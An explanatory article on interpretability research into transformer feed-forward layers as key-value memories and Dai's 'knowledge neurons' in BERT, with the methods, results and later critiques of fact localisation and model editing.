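# Damai Dai's knowledge neurons and the view of feed-forward layers as key-value memories

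## How a feed-forward layer can be read as a memory

A language model is a computer program that predicts the next word of a text or a word that someone has blanked out. Training on large collections of writing also gives the model a good deal of factual knowledge. For example, a decent model given "The capital of Ireland is" will rank "Dublin" first. No programmer entered that fact, so it must be stored somewhere in the model's weights, the millions or billions of numbers that training adjusts, and the question is where.

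Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020) proposed in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories* that a feed-forward layer works as a memory in which keys match patterns in the text and values hold predictions. In 2021 Damai Dai and colleagues at Peking University and Microsoft Research built on that idea. They reported that a handful of units in these layers, which they named knowledge neurons, express a given fact in Google's language model BERT.

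### The parts of a transformer

Both groups worked on transformers, which Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues introduced in *Attention Is All You Need* (2017) and which most language models still use. A transformer cuts text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers. The vectors then pass through a stack of blocks, each with two parts, attention and a feed-forward layer. Attention moves information between positions by computing, at each token, a weighted average over vectors from other positions. In the Ireland sentence, this can give the vector at "is" some information about Ireland. The feed-forward layer then processes each position separately, so it can use that information at "is" only because attention brought it there.

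Each part adds its output to the vector rather than overwriting it, so Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, define the residual stream as the sum of the starting token vector and the outputs of all attention and feed-forward layers so far. After the last layer, the model scores the final vector against one vector for each token in its vocabulary. The softmax function turns those scores into probabilities by exponentiating them and dividing each result by their total.

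The GPT family and the model that Geva's group studied predict the next token using only the tokens before it. BERT fills in a masked word and can use the text on both sides of it. The feed-forward layer has the same two-matrix form in both kinds of model. With vectors of length *d*, it typically has 8*d*² weights per block and attention has 4*d*², so the feed-forward layer holds two thirds of the weights in each block.

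### Keys, values and a missing normalisation

Write *x* for the vector that enters a feed-forward layer at one position. Leaving out constant terms, the layer computes

FF(*x*) = *f*(*x* · *K*ᵀ) · *V*

*K* and *V* are the two weight matrices. Row *i* of *K* is a key, row *i* of *V* is a value, and the pair belongs to neuron *i*, one of the units between the matrices. The product *x* · *K*ᵀ gives one number per neuron, which is large when *x* points in the same direction as that neuron's key. The function *f* then acts on each number separately. In the model Geva's group studied, *f* is ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. The result is the neuron's activation, which Geva and colleagues call the memory coefficient. Multiplying the activations by *V* adds up all the values, each scaled by its neuron's activation.

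Geva's group set this beside the memory of Sukhbaatar, Szlam and colleagues (2015), in *End-To-End Memory Networks*, which in the same notation is

MN(*x*) = softmax(*x* · *K*ᵀ) · *V*

The formulas differ in one place. The memory network normalises its weights so that they sum to one, and the feed-forward layer doesn't. A toy case with three neurons and *x* = (1, 2) makes the difference concrete (softmax weights rounded):

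| Neuron | Key | *x* · key | ReLU activation | Softmax weight | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 0) | 1 | 1 | 0.26 | (3, 0) |
| 2 | (0, 1) | 2 | 2 | 0.71 | (0, 1) |
| 3 | (−1, 0) | −1 | 0 | 0.04 | (5, 5) |

The feed-forward layer outputs 1·(3, 0) + 2·(0, 1) + 0·(5, 5) = (3, 2). The softmax memory outputs roughly (0.95, 0.88), because softmax gives the third value a small weight and makes the weights sum to 1, so if one neuron's weight rises, the others' must fall. ReLU doesn't have this constraint. *One Wide Feedforward is All You Need* (2023) points out that several keys can therefore contribute heavily to the same output. This makes it easy for a layer to blend many memories, and nothing in particular makes it pick one.

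Another difference, which the formulas don't show, is how long the contents last. The 2015 network had a short-term memory, which stored the sentences of the story it was reading, such as "Sam picks up an apple", so that it could look them up to answer a question about that story. A feed-forward layer's keys and values are weights, which stay the same from one text to the next once training ends, so if they are a memory at all, they are a long-term one.

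### The analogy before 2020

*The Dual Form of Neural Networks Revisited* (Irie, Csordás and Schmidhuber, 2022) traces the comparison back to an appendix in the third version of the original transformer paper. There Vaswani and colleagues described the feed-forward layer as attention over parameters. They also replaced each feed-forward layer with an attention layer whose keys and values were trainable weights, keeping the number of weights the same. On English-to-German translation, the standard model scored 25.8 BLEU (a measure of overlap with human translations). One replacement scored 25.5 and another 25.9, though training took 16 hours instead of 12.

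In *Augmenting Self-attention with Persistent Memory* (2019), Sukhbaatar, Grave and colleagues removed the feed-forward layer. They replaced its ReLU with a softmax, dropped the constant terms, and added the resulting key-value pairs to those that attention already uses. Their language models performed as well without the separate layer. They described the added vectors as storing information that doesn't depend on the immediate context, such as general knowledge about the task.

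An explicit memory can therefore replace a feed-forward layer, but as Geva's group noted, this doesn't show what an ordinary feed-forward layer contains. The formula above doesn't show it either, since it holds just as well for random weights. Irie and colleagues show how widely the key-value form applies. Any linear layer trained by gradient descent (the standard training method, which adjusts weights to reduce error) is exactly equal to its starting weights plus a key-value memory of every training input, each paired with its error signal. The underlying mathematics dates from 1964. Calling a layer a key-value memory is therefore close to restating what it computes. It is a more substantive claim that individual keys and values mean something, and Geva's group needed experiments to test it.

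### What Geva's group found

"Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories" studies a published 16-layer next-word model trained on about 100 million tokens of Wikipedia. Each layer has 4,096 neurons with one key each, for a total of 65,536 keys.

The researchers sampled ten keys per layer, 160 in total. For each key, they ran every prefix of the training sentences (the first word, the first two words, and so on) through the model and kept the 25 that activated the key's neuron most strongly. Graduate students in language processing, one per key, read these prefixes and wrote down any pattern that appeared in at least three of the prefixes. They found at least one pattern for every key and 3.6 on average, and the patterns covered 65–80% of the prefixes.

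In layers 1–9 the patterns were mostly shallow, often a shared last word. For example, a key in layer 1 activated on prefixes ending in "substitutes". From layer 10 up the patterns were more often semantic, such as text about television shows for a key in layer 16. A separate test on 1,600 keys fits this. Deleting the last word of a prefix changed the activation more than deleting the first, but deleting the last word had less effect in the upper layers, where the keys seem to depend less on exact wording.

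Some of the patterns cover prefixes with different meanings. The top prefixes for one key in layer 5 nearly all end in "press", but some are about players pressing buttons and others are about post-match press conferences.

A value is a vector of the same length as the residual stream, so one can score it against the vocabulary as if it were the model's final vector and find the highest-scoring token. Geva's group compared that token with the one that followed the prefix that most strongly activated the corresponding key. The two almost never matched in layers 1–10. From layer 11, the match rate rose to as much as 3.5%, compared with 0.0004% for a random guess from a vocabulary of about 270,000 tokens.

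That is thousands of times better than chance, but at least 96% of neurons failed the test even in the best layer. The test is strict because it compares only one top token with one prefix. It also assumes that every layer represents words in the same way as the final one, which the researchers call naive. They had more success with the 100 values that made the most confident predictions, 97 of which were in layers 11–16. For 46 of the 100, the predicted word followed at least one of the key's top 50 prefixes. The best cases look like stock phrases. For example, a value favouring "part" matched the next word for 92% of its key's top prefixes, including one ending "owing in large".

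A layer's output combines many memories. On 4,000 random prefixes from text outside the training set, between 10% and 50% of a layer's neurons were active at once, or roughly 400 to 2,000 neurons. The researchers compared the top token for the layer's whole output with the top token for each individual value. In every layer, the output's top token matched none of the values' top tokens in at least about 68% of cases. Similarly, the toy example's output, (3, 2), does not point in the same direction as any single value.

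When a neuron's prediction matched its layer's, the predicted token was a common word like "the" or "of" in 60% of cases, and the prefix had fewer than five tokens in 43%. Geva's group suggest that the model may store very common patterns in single neurons and combine several neurons to handle the rest.

The layers combine in a similar way. For about a third of prefixes, the model's final prediction was already the top token in the residual stream in the bottom few layers. When a feed-forward layer changed the top token, the new one was usually a compromise that neither the layer nor the incoming stream had ranked first, and rarely the layer's own top token.

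### Are single neurons readable?

Since 2023, many researchers have turned to sparse autoencoders instead of single neurons, because one neuron often activates on several unrelated things. A sparse autoencoder is a second network, trained separately to rebuild a vector from inside the model as a sum of a few "features" from a large learned dictionary. Researchers hope that each feature stands for one thing. A transcoder is similar, but it imitates a whole feed-forward layer, from input to output, using sparse features in place of neurons.

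A feed-forward layer already writes its output as a sum of vectors with coefficients, so one can ask whether the features a sparse autoencoder learns improve on the layer's own. *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (Ye, Suzuki and colleagues, 2025) evaluated neurons in five models from the Gemma, Llama, GPT-2 and Pythia families on SAEBench, a benchmark for sparse autoencoders. It also tested a variant that keeps only the ten strongest activations at each token.

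Two of the automatic measures are easy to explain. For the description score, GPT-4o writes a summary of what activates a feature and then uses the summary to predict activations on new text. For the probing score, a simple classifier tries to detect a concept from a few features. For a human check, one of the researchers read the top ten texts for 50 features of each kind without knowing which kind they were. These are the results for a middle layer of Gemma-2-2B:

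| Source of features | Description score | Probing score | Conceptual (of 50) | Uninterpretable (of 50) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain neurons | 0.710 | 0.827 | 8 | 36 |
| Neurons, ten strongest only | 0.772 | 0.768 | 9 | 32 |
| Sparse autoencoder | 0.782 | 0.846 | 9 | 35 |
| Transcoder | 0.790 | 0.854 | 11 | 23 |
| Random weights | 0.679 | 0.798 | not tested | not tested |

The autoencoder's learned features do slightly better than neurons on both automatic scores. Neurons do better on absorption, which measures how far a simple concept gets split across several features (0.000 against 0.087 for the autoencoder, where lower is better). These results call for caution, because a layer with random weights (bottom row) gets most of the way to the same scores. In the human check, the reader could not interpret 36 of the 50 plain neurons or 35 of the 50 autoencoder features.

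That fits poorly with the earlier finding of a pattern for every key. The models differ, but the standard for counting a pattern probably matters more. Geva's annotators counted a pattern if at least three of the 25 prefixes shared it, while Ye's annotator judged whether the top texts as a whole showed a clear pattern.

Both studies also looked only at the texts that activate a neuron most. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (Shabalin and Piotrowski, 2026) also examined weaker activations in Gemma 3 4B. Neurons were about as clean as transcoder features at their highest activations, but their scores fell noticeably further than the features' scores when the samples came from the full range. A label based on the top 25 prefixes may therefore be a poor guide to what a neuron does on an ordinary sentence.

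In 2025, Ye and colleagues found that 66% of transcoder features resembled no neuron in the layer, but they couldn't tell whether the transcoder had split neurons into simpler parts or produced spurious features. Across 13 transcoders, Shabalin and Piotrowski found that features closely matching a single neuron are a minority of the dictionary but account for about half of all feature activity in late layers. They also make up most of the features that reappear when the transcoder is retrained from a different random start. This suggests that neurons are a better unit of analysis than their reputation implies, at least in later layers. Arora and colleagues reached a similar view after finding that about 200 neurons were enough to account almost perfectly for how Llama 3.1 8B chooses between singular and plural verbs.

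### Text patterns and facts

A neuron can be readable without storing a relational fact, which is a triple such as Ireland, capital, Dublin. None of the example patterns that Geva's group printed has that form. The closest is a key in layer 10 that they labelled as a "part of" relation. Its top prefixes include a woman on a team, a man in the Indian delegation and *Toy Story* on a list of films. These share a relation but no particular subject or object. To store the fact about Dublin in one neuron, a model would need a key that matches Ireland together with "capital" and a value that favours Dublin, and nobody had looked for such a neuron.

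If a typical prediction blends hundreds of values, as the aggregation results suggest, a fact might be spread over many neurons, none of which favours the answer by itself. The evidence was correlational. Geva's group observed which texts went with high activations but didn't suppress a neuron (set its activation to zero) to see whether the prediction changed.

Some later summaries go beyond these limits. *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models* (2026) describes the neurons of the 2020 work as detectors of textual patterns that promote vocabulary items, which is about right. The survey *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (2026) credits both Geva's and Dai's groups with a picture in which the layer detects "Knowledge Keys" and writes retrieved knowledge back to the residual stream. It was Dai's group that tried to extend the account from patterns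 to knowledge.

Geva and colleagues expected their observations to carry over to BERT and to translation models, but left the test to future work. Dai's group applied the memory view to BERT. They started with a known fact and searched for the neurons that raise the probability of its answer, whereas Geva's group had started with individual neurons and looked for the text that activated them.

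## How Dai's group searched for the neurons behind a fact

Damai Dai did the work during an internship at Microsoft Research while a doctoral student at Peking University. According to Tech Buzz China (2026), Dai finished the doctorate in 2024 under Zhifang Sui, one of the study's co-authors. Dai, Dong and colleagues (2021) described the method and the first results in *Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers*. Dai, Dong and colleagues (2022) published a revised version under the same title, with many more facts, different settings and more cautious wording.

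Dai's group followed Geva's group in viewing a feed-forward layer as keys and values. Like Vaswani and colleagues, they pointed to the layer's resemblance to attention. They added the hypothesis that these memories hold relational facts and that a few neurons express each fact. They devised a way to find the neurons for a given fact, then changed those neurons to see how this affected the model's answer.

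### Scoring one neuron

Dai's group starts with a fact such as (Ireland, capital, Dublin), turns it into a sentence with a blank, "The capital of Ireland is ___", and measures the probability that BERT-base assigns to "Dublin". BERT-base has 12 feed-forward layers of 3,072 neurons each, or 36,864 in total. Each neuron gets an attribution score for how much its activation at the blank contributes to the probability of "Dublin".

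The gradient, the rate at which Dublin's probability changes when the activation moves slightly, can be a misleading score, as Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017) showed in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*. In their example, a function rises from 0 to 1 as its input goes from 0 to 1, and then stays flat. At an input of 2 the gradient is zero, so the input gets a score of zero, even though the output would be 0 if the input were 0. The gradient would also miss a neuron that has already raised Dublin's probability as far as it can.

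Their alternative, integrated gradients, moves in a straight line from a neutral baseline to the actual input and adds up the gradients along the way. Dai's group applied this to neurons, with an activation of zero as the baseline. Write *a* for a neuron's normal activation, and P(*u*) for the probability of "Dublin" when one fixes that neuron at *u* and leaves the others alone. The score is

score = *a* · ∫₀¹ P′(*αa*) d*α*

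where P′ is the gradient and *α* runs from 0 (neuron off) to 1 (neuron at its normal activation). The group approximated the integral in 20 steps:

score ≈ (*a*/20) · [P′(*a*/20) + P′(2*a*/20) + … + P′(*a*)]

Substituting *u* = *αa* turns the exact integral into the integral of P′(*u*) from 0 to *a*, which is P(*a*) − P(0). So the score, as the formula defines it, is how much the probability of "Dublin" falls when that neuron is set to zero. If the probability is normally 0.50, and 0.45 with the neuron at zero, the score is 0.05. This is a special case of a property that Sundararajan and colleagues call completeness, which means that the scores of all the inputs add up to the difference between the actual output and the baseline output. If only one input changes, its score is the whole difference.

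Running the model twice, once with the neuron on and once with it off, would give the same number without any gradients. The group probably used 20 steps because it didn't vary one neuron at a time. It reported that finding the neurons for a fact with nine prompts took 13.3 seconds. Varying each neuron separately would take 12 layers × 3,072 neurons × 20 steps × 9 prompts, or about 6.6 million gradient computations, which is half a million per second. Scaling all the neurons in a layer up from zero together would require only one computation per step for the whole layer, reducing the total to 12 × 20 × 9 = 2,160, which is plausible for 13 seconds on one graphics processor.

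When a whole layer is scaled together, completeness applies only to the layer, so its 3,072 scores add up to the probability lost by suppressing all of its neurons at once. A single neuron's score needn't match the effect of suppressing it alone. Sundararajan and colleagues give an example in which the two differ. Suppose a function returns the smaller of two inputs, which are 1 and 3, and the baseline is zero for both. As the inputs grow together from the baseline, the first is always the smaller, so integrated gradients assigns it all the credit. Yet setting the second input to zero would also take the output from 1 to 0.

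### From 36,864 neurons to about four

A neuron that scores high on one sentence might be responding to the wording rather than the fact, so Dai's group used several wordings of each fact, such as "Ireland's capital is ___" and "___ is the capital of Ireland". The wordings came from ParaRel, a dataset of sentence templates written by experts. The group used the 34 relations that had at least four templates.

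For each sentence expressing the fact, Dai's group kept the neurons that scored above 0.2 times the highest score. From these, they kept only the neurons that passed on a large enough share of the sentences. They reasoned that neurons for the fact would recur across different wordings, while neurons for grammar or particular words would vary.

In the 2022 version, the group covered 27,738 facts and found an average of 4.13 knowledge neurons per fact, mostly in the top layers. The number is small partly because they adjusted the required share for each relation until an average of two to five neurons remained. In the first version, they had used a fixed share of 50% and a stricter score threshold of 0.3 times the maximum, and found 5.99 neurons per fact.

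The threshold is also relative, so at least one neuron passes on every sentence where any score is positive, even if BERT gives the right answer almost no probability. It also excludes neurons that lower the probability of the right answer. Such neurons are common. In *Neuron Empirical Gradient*, Zhao, Jiang and Yoshinaga (2024) changed randomly chosen neurons in BERT-base one at a time and found that raising the activation of about half of them made the correct answer less likely.

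Another difficulty is that the different wordings of a fact share more than the fact itself. Every sentence about Ireland's capital has a blank where a capital city belongs, and the answer is always "Dublin". A neuron that makes the model more likely to answer with any capital city, or with "Dublin" in particular, could pass the filter without connecting Ireland to Dublin.

Comparing the neurons of different facts gives some idea of how often this happens. Two facts with the same relation, such as the capitals of Ireland and France, shared 1.23 neurons on average, while two facts with different relations shared 0.09. So the neurons aren't just generic ones that help with every blank. But nearly a third of a typical fact's neurons also turn up for another fact with the same relation, and these are probably about the relation or the type of answer.

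Some facts with different relations also share neurons. In examples printed in the first version, neuron 1,122 in layer 10 belongs to two facts whose answers are capital cities: that Baku is the capital of Azerbaijan and that the composer Kurt Schwertsik was born in Vienna.

### Suppressing and doubling the neurons

The group next ran BERT with a fact's knowledge neurons set to zero, and again with their activations doubled. The results of both versions point the same way:

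| | First version (2021) | Published version (2022) |
|---|---|---|
| Facts | 50 per relation | 27,738 in total |
| Score threshold | 0.3 × maximum | 0.2 × maximum |
| Neurons per fact | 5.99 | 4.13 |
| Correct probability after suppression | −37.03% | −29.03% |
| Correct probability after doubling | +46.42% | +31.17% |

These are relative changes. If "Dublin" started at a probability of 0.50, then at the 2022 averages, suppressing the neurons would lower it to about 0.35 and doubling their activations would raise it to about 0.66. That is a large effect for about four neurons out of 36,864, but even after suppression, "Dublin" would keep about 70% of its probability and might well remain the top answer. Most of its support must therefore come from elsewhere or survive the loss of these neurons.

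The group tested the neurons on the same ParaRel sentences it had used to choose them, which makes the drop less surprising. If it had computed the score one neuron at a time, it would have picked neurons because suppressing them lowers the correct probability, so a drop would be expected. Only the size of the combined effect would be new information, since neurons can interact when the group suppresses several together.

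With whole-layer scaling, the result isn't guaranteed in this way, but the selection still favours something close to it. In BERT-base, Zhao and colleagues found a correlation of 0.74 between integrated-gradient scores and the measured slope of the correct answer's probability as a single neuron changes. The match shouldn't be perfect, because the score also includes the neuron's activation as a factor.

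Doubling the activations probably adds little to the evidence from zeroing them, even though it takes the neurons outside the range used for the score. For 92% of the neurons that Zhao and colleagues sampled in BERT-base, the probability of the correct answer changed almost linearly when they shifted the activation by up to 2 in either direction. If the response is linear, doubling an activation raises the probability by as much as zeroing the activation lowers it. Knowledge neurons aren't a random sample, and their larger effects may be less linear, but the similar sizes of the two average changes (29% and 31%) are consistent with a nearly linear response.

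The better evidence in this experiment is that the same changes had little effect on an unrelated fact, which the group tested in the first version. Suppressing the neurons lowered the probability of that fact's correct answer by 0.39%, and doubling their activations lowered it by 0.15%. The score didn't guarantee such small effects, because the group computed it without looking at any other fact. The result rules out the possibility that the neurons matter to BERT's predictions in general. But because the comparison fact was unrelated, it doesn't show whether suppressing the neurons for Ireland's capital would also affect BERT's prediction of France's capital.

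An open-source replication, *knowledge neurons*, used the first version's thresholds on a variant of BERT-base that ignores capital letters. It gave similar results for suppression and doubling, with slightly more effect on the comparison facts. According to the replication's notes, this may be because the code didn't require the comparison fact to have a different relation, so it may sometimes have picked a closely related fact. The notes also list a check that the original method lacks, which is to discard neurons that also respond to sentences expressing a different fact in the same way.

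### Sentences from the web

Dai's group acknowledged in the first version that it would be somewhat unfair to compare activations on the ParaRel sentences, because they had used those sentences to identify the neurons. So they collected new ones through the Bing search engine. For the Irish example, the test compares the average activation of the knowledge neurons on three kinds of sentence:

| Sentence | Blank | Average activation (2022) |
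|---|---|---|
| Mentions Ireland and Dublin | "Dublin" | 0.485 |
| Mentions Ireland but not Dublin | A random word | 0.019 |
| Chosen at random from the collection | Varies | −0.018 |

(BERT's activation function, unlike ReLU, lets small negative values through.)

This test provides more independent evidence than the suppression test because the new sentences weren't used to choose the neurons and are worded very differently from the templates. It also measures how active the neurons are, whereas the score tracks the change in probability. The averages show that neurons that contribute to an answer such as "Dublin" on the templates aren't usually silent on ordinary text about Ireland's capital.

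But the kinds of sentence differ in what the blank hides as well as in whether they express the fact. A city belongs in a blank that replaces "Dublin", while almost anything could belong in one that replaces a random word. A neuron that activates wherever a capital city belongs would therefore produce a similar gap. Separating the two explanations would require sentences about France's capital with "Paris" blanked out. The random sentences are no substitute, since they come from many relations.

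For the Azerbaijan fact, the group's first version ranked web sentences containing both "Azerbaijan" and "Baku", with "Baku" blanked out, by the neurons' average activation. The average was 9.40 on a sentence that calls Baku "the capital and largest city of Azerbaijan" and 0.54 on one about the time of sunrise in Baku. Because both sentences have the same names and the same missing word, the difference is some evidence that the neurons respond to the relation and don't just detect a missing city. It doesn't show whether they respond to Azerbaijan's capital specifically or to capitals in general.

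### Changing the weights

Suppression lasts only while the model runs. Dai's group also tried model editing, which changes the weights permanently, without any further training. Suppose one wants BERT to name Cork as the capital of Ireland. The method takes the value of each of the fact's knowledge neurons, subtracts the embedding of "Dublin" (the vector that represents the word in BERT) and adds eight times the embedding of "Cork":

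new value = old value − embedding("Dublin") + 8 · embedding("Cork")

The keys are unchanged, so the neurons still activate on the same sentences, but they now push the residual stream towards "Cork". The group's released code, Hunter-DDM's *knowledge-neurons*, also sets the multipliers to 1 and 8. The first version had no multipliers, and in it the group showed three hand-picked successes. In one of them, editing the values of five neurons changed BERT's answer for the official language of Haiti from English to French.

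According to the 2022 version, the edit changed BERT's answer in 48.5% of cases, and in 34.4% it changed it to the intended answer. BERT kept its original answer about half the time, despite a strong push towards another one.

A successful edit shows that the neurons are active on the sentence and that what they write can reach the output, but it doesn't show that their old values held "Dublin". The edit adds eight times as much of the new word as it removes of the old one, so it could work on any neuron that activates strongly at the right moment.

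The group also tried to erase whole relations, intending the method for private information about people. In the 2022 version, they took the 20 neurons that recurred most often across a relation's facts and set their values to zero. For place of birth, this raised BERT's perplexity from 1,450 to 2,996. Perplexity is the inverse of the geometric average probability that a model gives the right words, so a higher number means worse predictions. The average probability BERT gave the correct birthplace was already tiny, at about 1 in 1,450, and it halved to about 1 in 3,000.

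The first version's figures make the same point in terms of correct answers. There the group identified neurons that at least five facts of a relation shared, and replaced their values with the embedding of the token that stands for unknown words:

| Relation | Values replaced | Correct before | Correct after | Perplexity on other relations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Place of birth | 6 | 2.62% | 1.08% | 123.1 → 131.6 |
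| Citizenship | 18 | 43.33% | 26.44% | 142.0 → 144.7 |
| Occupation | 9 | 1.09% | 0.55% | 121.9 → 126.5 |
| Work location | 27 | 32.40% | 12.80% | 135.7 → 154.2 |

BERT knew almost no birthplaces or occupations, so there was little to erase. Citizenship and work location are better tests. Relative to its starting level, accuracy fell by 39% for citizenship and 60% for work location, a large drop for erasing so few values, and accuracy on other relations fell much less. But BERT still answered more than a quarter of the citizenship questions correctly, so the method would not be good enough for removing private information. Because the method picks neurons that many facts share, its success is better evidence of where BERT handles a relation than of where it keeps one person's details.

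### The group's own caution

Dai and colleagues softened their claims between the two versions of the abstract. In 2021, they wrote that the activation of knowledge neurons is "highly correlated" with the expression of their facts. In 2022, they changed this to "positively correlated" and described the work as "preliminary studies". They also replaced the statement that the neurons can be used to edit facts with a report of an attempt to do so. The softer wording suits the evidence better because the experiments compare average activations and average changes in probability, which show the direction of the relationship but not how closely activation and expression are related from one fact to the next.

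The group also named several limits. They tested only relational facts in fill-in-the-blank sentences, although much ordinary text expresses knowledge less directly. Each answer had to be a single word, which leaves out many names. They ran their experiments only on BERT-base but expected the method to work on other models, and they suggested trying multilingual models next. They left open whether a model can use a stored fact for anything beyond filling in the blank, such as reasoning from it.

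## Whether knowledge neurons store facts

Saying that a neuron stores the fact that Dublin is the capital of Ireland can mean any of three things, which need different evidence:

- **Control:** changing the neuron changes the model's answer.
- **Specificity:** the neuron matters for this fact and for little else.
- **Content:** the neuron's own weights link Ireland to Dublin, with a key that matches Ireland's capital and a value that favours "Dublin".

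A neuron that raises the probability of every capital city would have control but not specificity or content. A neuron could be specific without having content if it activated only for Ireland and its output led later layers to supply the capital.

The suppression tests by Dai's group gave good evidence that knowledge neurons help control whether a model recalls a fact. They also gave some evidence that this effect is specific to that fact, because recall of an unrelated fact barely changed. They gave much less evidence that the neurons contain the fact.

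### Neurons for grammar

In *What Does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to Do with Knowledge?*, Niu, Liu and colleagues (2024) applied Dai's search for knowledge neurons to grammar. They tested BERT-base on sentences such as "Carl cures ___ horses", where "those" is correct and "that" is not. For each determiner-noun pair, they placed the two words in 1,000 different sentences and looked for neurons that recurred. The same neuron turned up for every pair with "these" or "those", and another turned up for most pairs with "this" or "that".

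Suppressing the plural neuron also made "two", "both" and "several" less likely, although the search hadn't used those words. The neuron therefore has some general role in marking plurals. But suppression also lowered the probability of "scattered", which usually comes before a plural noun but not always, as in "scattered rioting". Niu's group concluded that the neuron reflects which words tend to occur together rather than a rule of grammar.

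The grammar neurons were in the same upper layers as the neurons for facts, and the search identified them about as clearly. Niu's group measured how similar the attribution scores were across prompts, on a scale from 0 (nothing in common) to 1 (the same pattern). Grammar tasks scored between 0.55 and 0.67, and a selection of factual relations scored between 0.26 and 0.68.

Dai's comparison of wordings couldn't filter out these neurons because Niu's sentences shared the same grammatical number. Finding grammar neurons doesn't refute Dai and colleagues, who had written that their method also applies to other types of knowledge. But it does show that the search can return a few neurons whether or not its target is a fact, so finding only a few neurons is not evidence that they store a fact.

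Niu's group also found that the neurons had limited control. BERT preferred the right determiner in all the sentences of the kind above before suppression and in 94.8% afterwards, the largest drop in the four grammar tests the group reported. This is a demanding test, because suppressing a neuron can make "those" much less likely without making it less likely than "that".

Knowledge neurons may store a fact even if suppressing them has only a weak effect, because a model may hold the same information in several places. *One Mind, Many Tongues* (2024) describes earlier work on "degenerate" knowledge neurons, where separate subsets of a fact's neurons can each express it. Kadir, Hossain and colleagues (2026) point out in *Where Do LLMs Retrieve Network Information?* that if one such neuron is removed, the others can still recover the fact.

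### Edits that mostly fail

Niu's group also cited the poor record of knowledge-neuron edits, using figures from Yao, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Editing Large Language Models*. Yao's group tested the method on two models far larger than BERT, T5-XL (3 billion weights) and GPT-J (6 billion), with two standard sets of facts to change:

| Model | Test set | Model gave the new answer | Unrelated answers unchanged |
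|---|---|---|---|
| T5-XL | ZsRE | 22.51% | 16.43% |
| T5-XL | CounterFact | 47.86% | 57.10% |
| GPT-J | ZsRE | 11.34% | 90.03% |
| GPT-J | CounterFact | 1.66% | 58.28% |

The best methods in the same comparison succeeded more than 99% of the time. In the comparison's GPT-J test on CounterFact, the knowledge-neuron method almost never produced the intended answer, but it changed about 42% of unrelated answers. Editing the neurons therefore affected the model's output, but it gave little control over the chosen fact and was not specific to it.

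Yao's group didn't test BERT, so these results don't show that the method fails on it. Dai's success rate on BERT was 34.4%, which is within the range in the table. Dai's group had called its edits a proof of concept and left precise editing for later work. *EasyEdit* (2023) gives a similar success rate of 28.95% for LLaMA-2 and suggests that the method may be better suited to smaller models, or to finding neurons rather than editing them.

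Failed edits are also weak evidence about what the neurons store. Dai's edit could fail because other neurons still support the old answer, or because a word's embedding is the wrong vector to add in the middle of a network. The success rates are stronger evidence against the method as an editing tool than against the idea that neurons hold facts.

### What counts as knowledge

Niu's group concluded that feed-forward layers hold "token expression patterns" rather than knowledge. They based this on the grammar results, the failed edits, and tests of another editing method called ROME. The patterns make certain words more likely in certain contexts. People can often describe them in linguistic terms, but they don't correspond neatly to either facts or rules of grammar.

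Part of this disagreement is about what "knowledge" means. Niu's group expects a model that knows a fact to apply it consistently. If an edit makes Rome the capital of Canada, the model should also complete "Rome is the capital of" with "Canada". If an edit changes what the model says about toothache, it should also change what the model says about "tooth pain". The group tested edits made with the ROME method, not Dai's neurons, and the changes often failed to carry over.

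But we should expect a key-value memory to fail the reversal test. If a key matches "the capital of Canada" and its value makes "Ottawa" more likely, that pair doesn't help answer a question that starts from Ottawa. Similarly, a printed phone book clearly stores numbers, even though it lists them by name and is little use for finding who has a given number. So failing to reverse a fact is a good reason to deny that a model understands it, but the model may still store it.

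The claim about patterns is harder to dismiss on specificity. If a neuron responds to a particular wording, it should stop affecting the answer when the same fact is asked for in different words. Chen, Cao and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Knowledge Localization*. They searched for neurons separately with each wording of a fact, then divided the number found with at least two wordings by the number found with at least one. A fact with its own fixed set of neurons would score close to 1.

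Most scores were far lower. Using a fixed cut-off, Chen's group classed 77% of facts in LLaMA 3 8B as inconsistent under all three search methods it tried, including Dai's, compared with 55% in LLaMA 2 7B and 42% in GPT-2. These percentages depend on the cut-off, but even the facts in LLaMA 3 that passed it scored only 0.16 on average with Dai's method. When the group erased the neurons for one wording of an inconsistent fact in LLaMA 3, the erasure carried over to other wordings only 4% of the time. Erasing the neurons for every wording raised this to 40% but also doubled the model's perplexity on ordinary text.

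Chen's group concluded that the neurons are tied to the query rather than the fact, and that attention helps select which ones become active. Much the same result could occur if the model stored several copies of a fact and each wording reached a different copy.

BERT shows signs of the same problem. Dai's group had adjusted the share of wordings on which a neuron had to pass, starting from 70%. When Niu's group kept it at 70%, facts about people's native languages had 0.2 neurons on average, so at least four in five of those facts had none, while facts about the instruments that musicians play had more than ten. The number of neurons per fact in BERT, about four on average, therefore varies widely between relations, and for some relations the search found neurons only after Dai's group relaxed the requirement.

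### The last layer of GPT-2 Small

Balogh (2026), in *Darkness Visible*, argues that knowledge neurons route information that comes from elsewhere. The study covers the last feed-forward layer of GPT-2 Small, a 12-layer model. For each of 20 factual prompts, Balogh scored that layer's 3,072 neurons with integrated gradients and took the top 20. Eight neurons were each in the top 20 for 16 to 19 of the prompts, although the answers were as different as "Paris", "Jupiter" and "Au" (the symbol for gold).

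Setting a prompt's top 20 neurons to zero raised the probability of the correct answer by 8.0 percentage points on average. The probability rose for 17 prompts, barely changed for two and fell for one. Balogh explains the increase by noting that many of these neurons push the output towards common words such as "the" and "and". On this account, attention has already brought the answer into the residual stream, and the neurons only strengthen or weaken it, which Balogh calls routing.

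Two further experiments tested whether the neurons store facts. In the first, Balogh took five pairs of countries and copied the top neurons' activations from one country's prompt into the other's. If the neurons' values held "Paris", this should have made "Paris" more likely in a sentence about Germany, but the copying transferred no facts. Five pairs are too few for a firm conclusion. The second experiment used 160 prompts and added up what the layer's roughly 3,040 remaining neurons wrote to the residual stream. The correct word was among the top ten in their combined output for only 18 prompts, and for none of the 15 about capital cities. This is fairly good evidence that GPT-2 Small doesn't look up capitals in its last layer.

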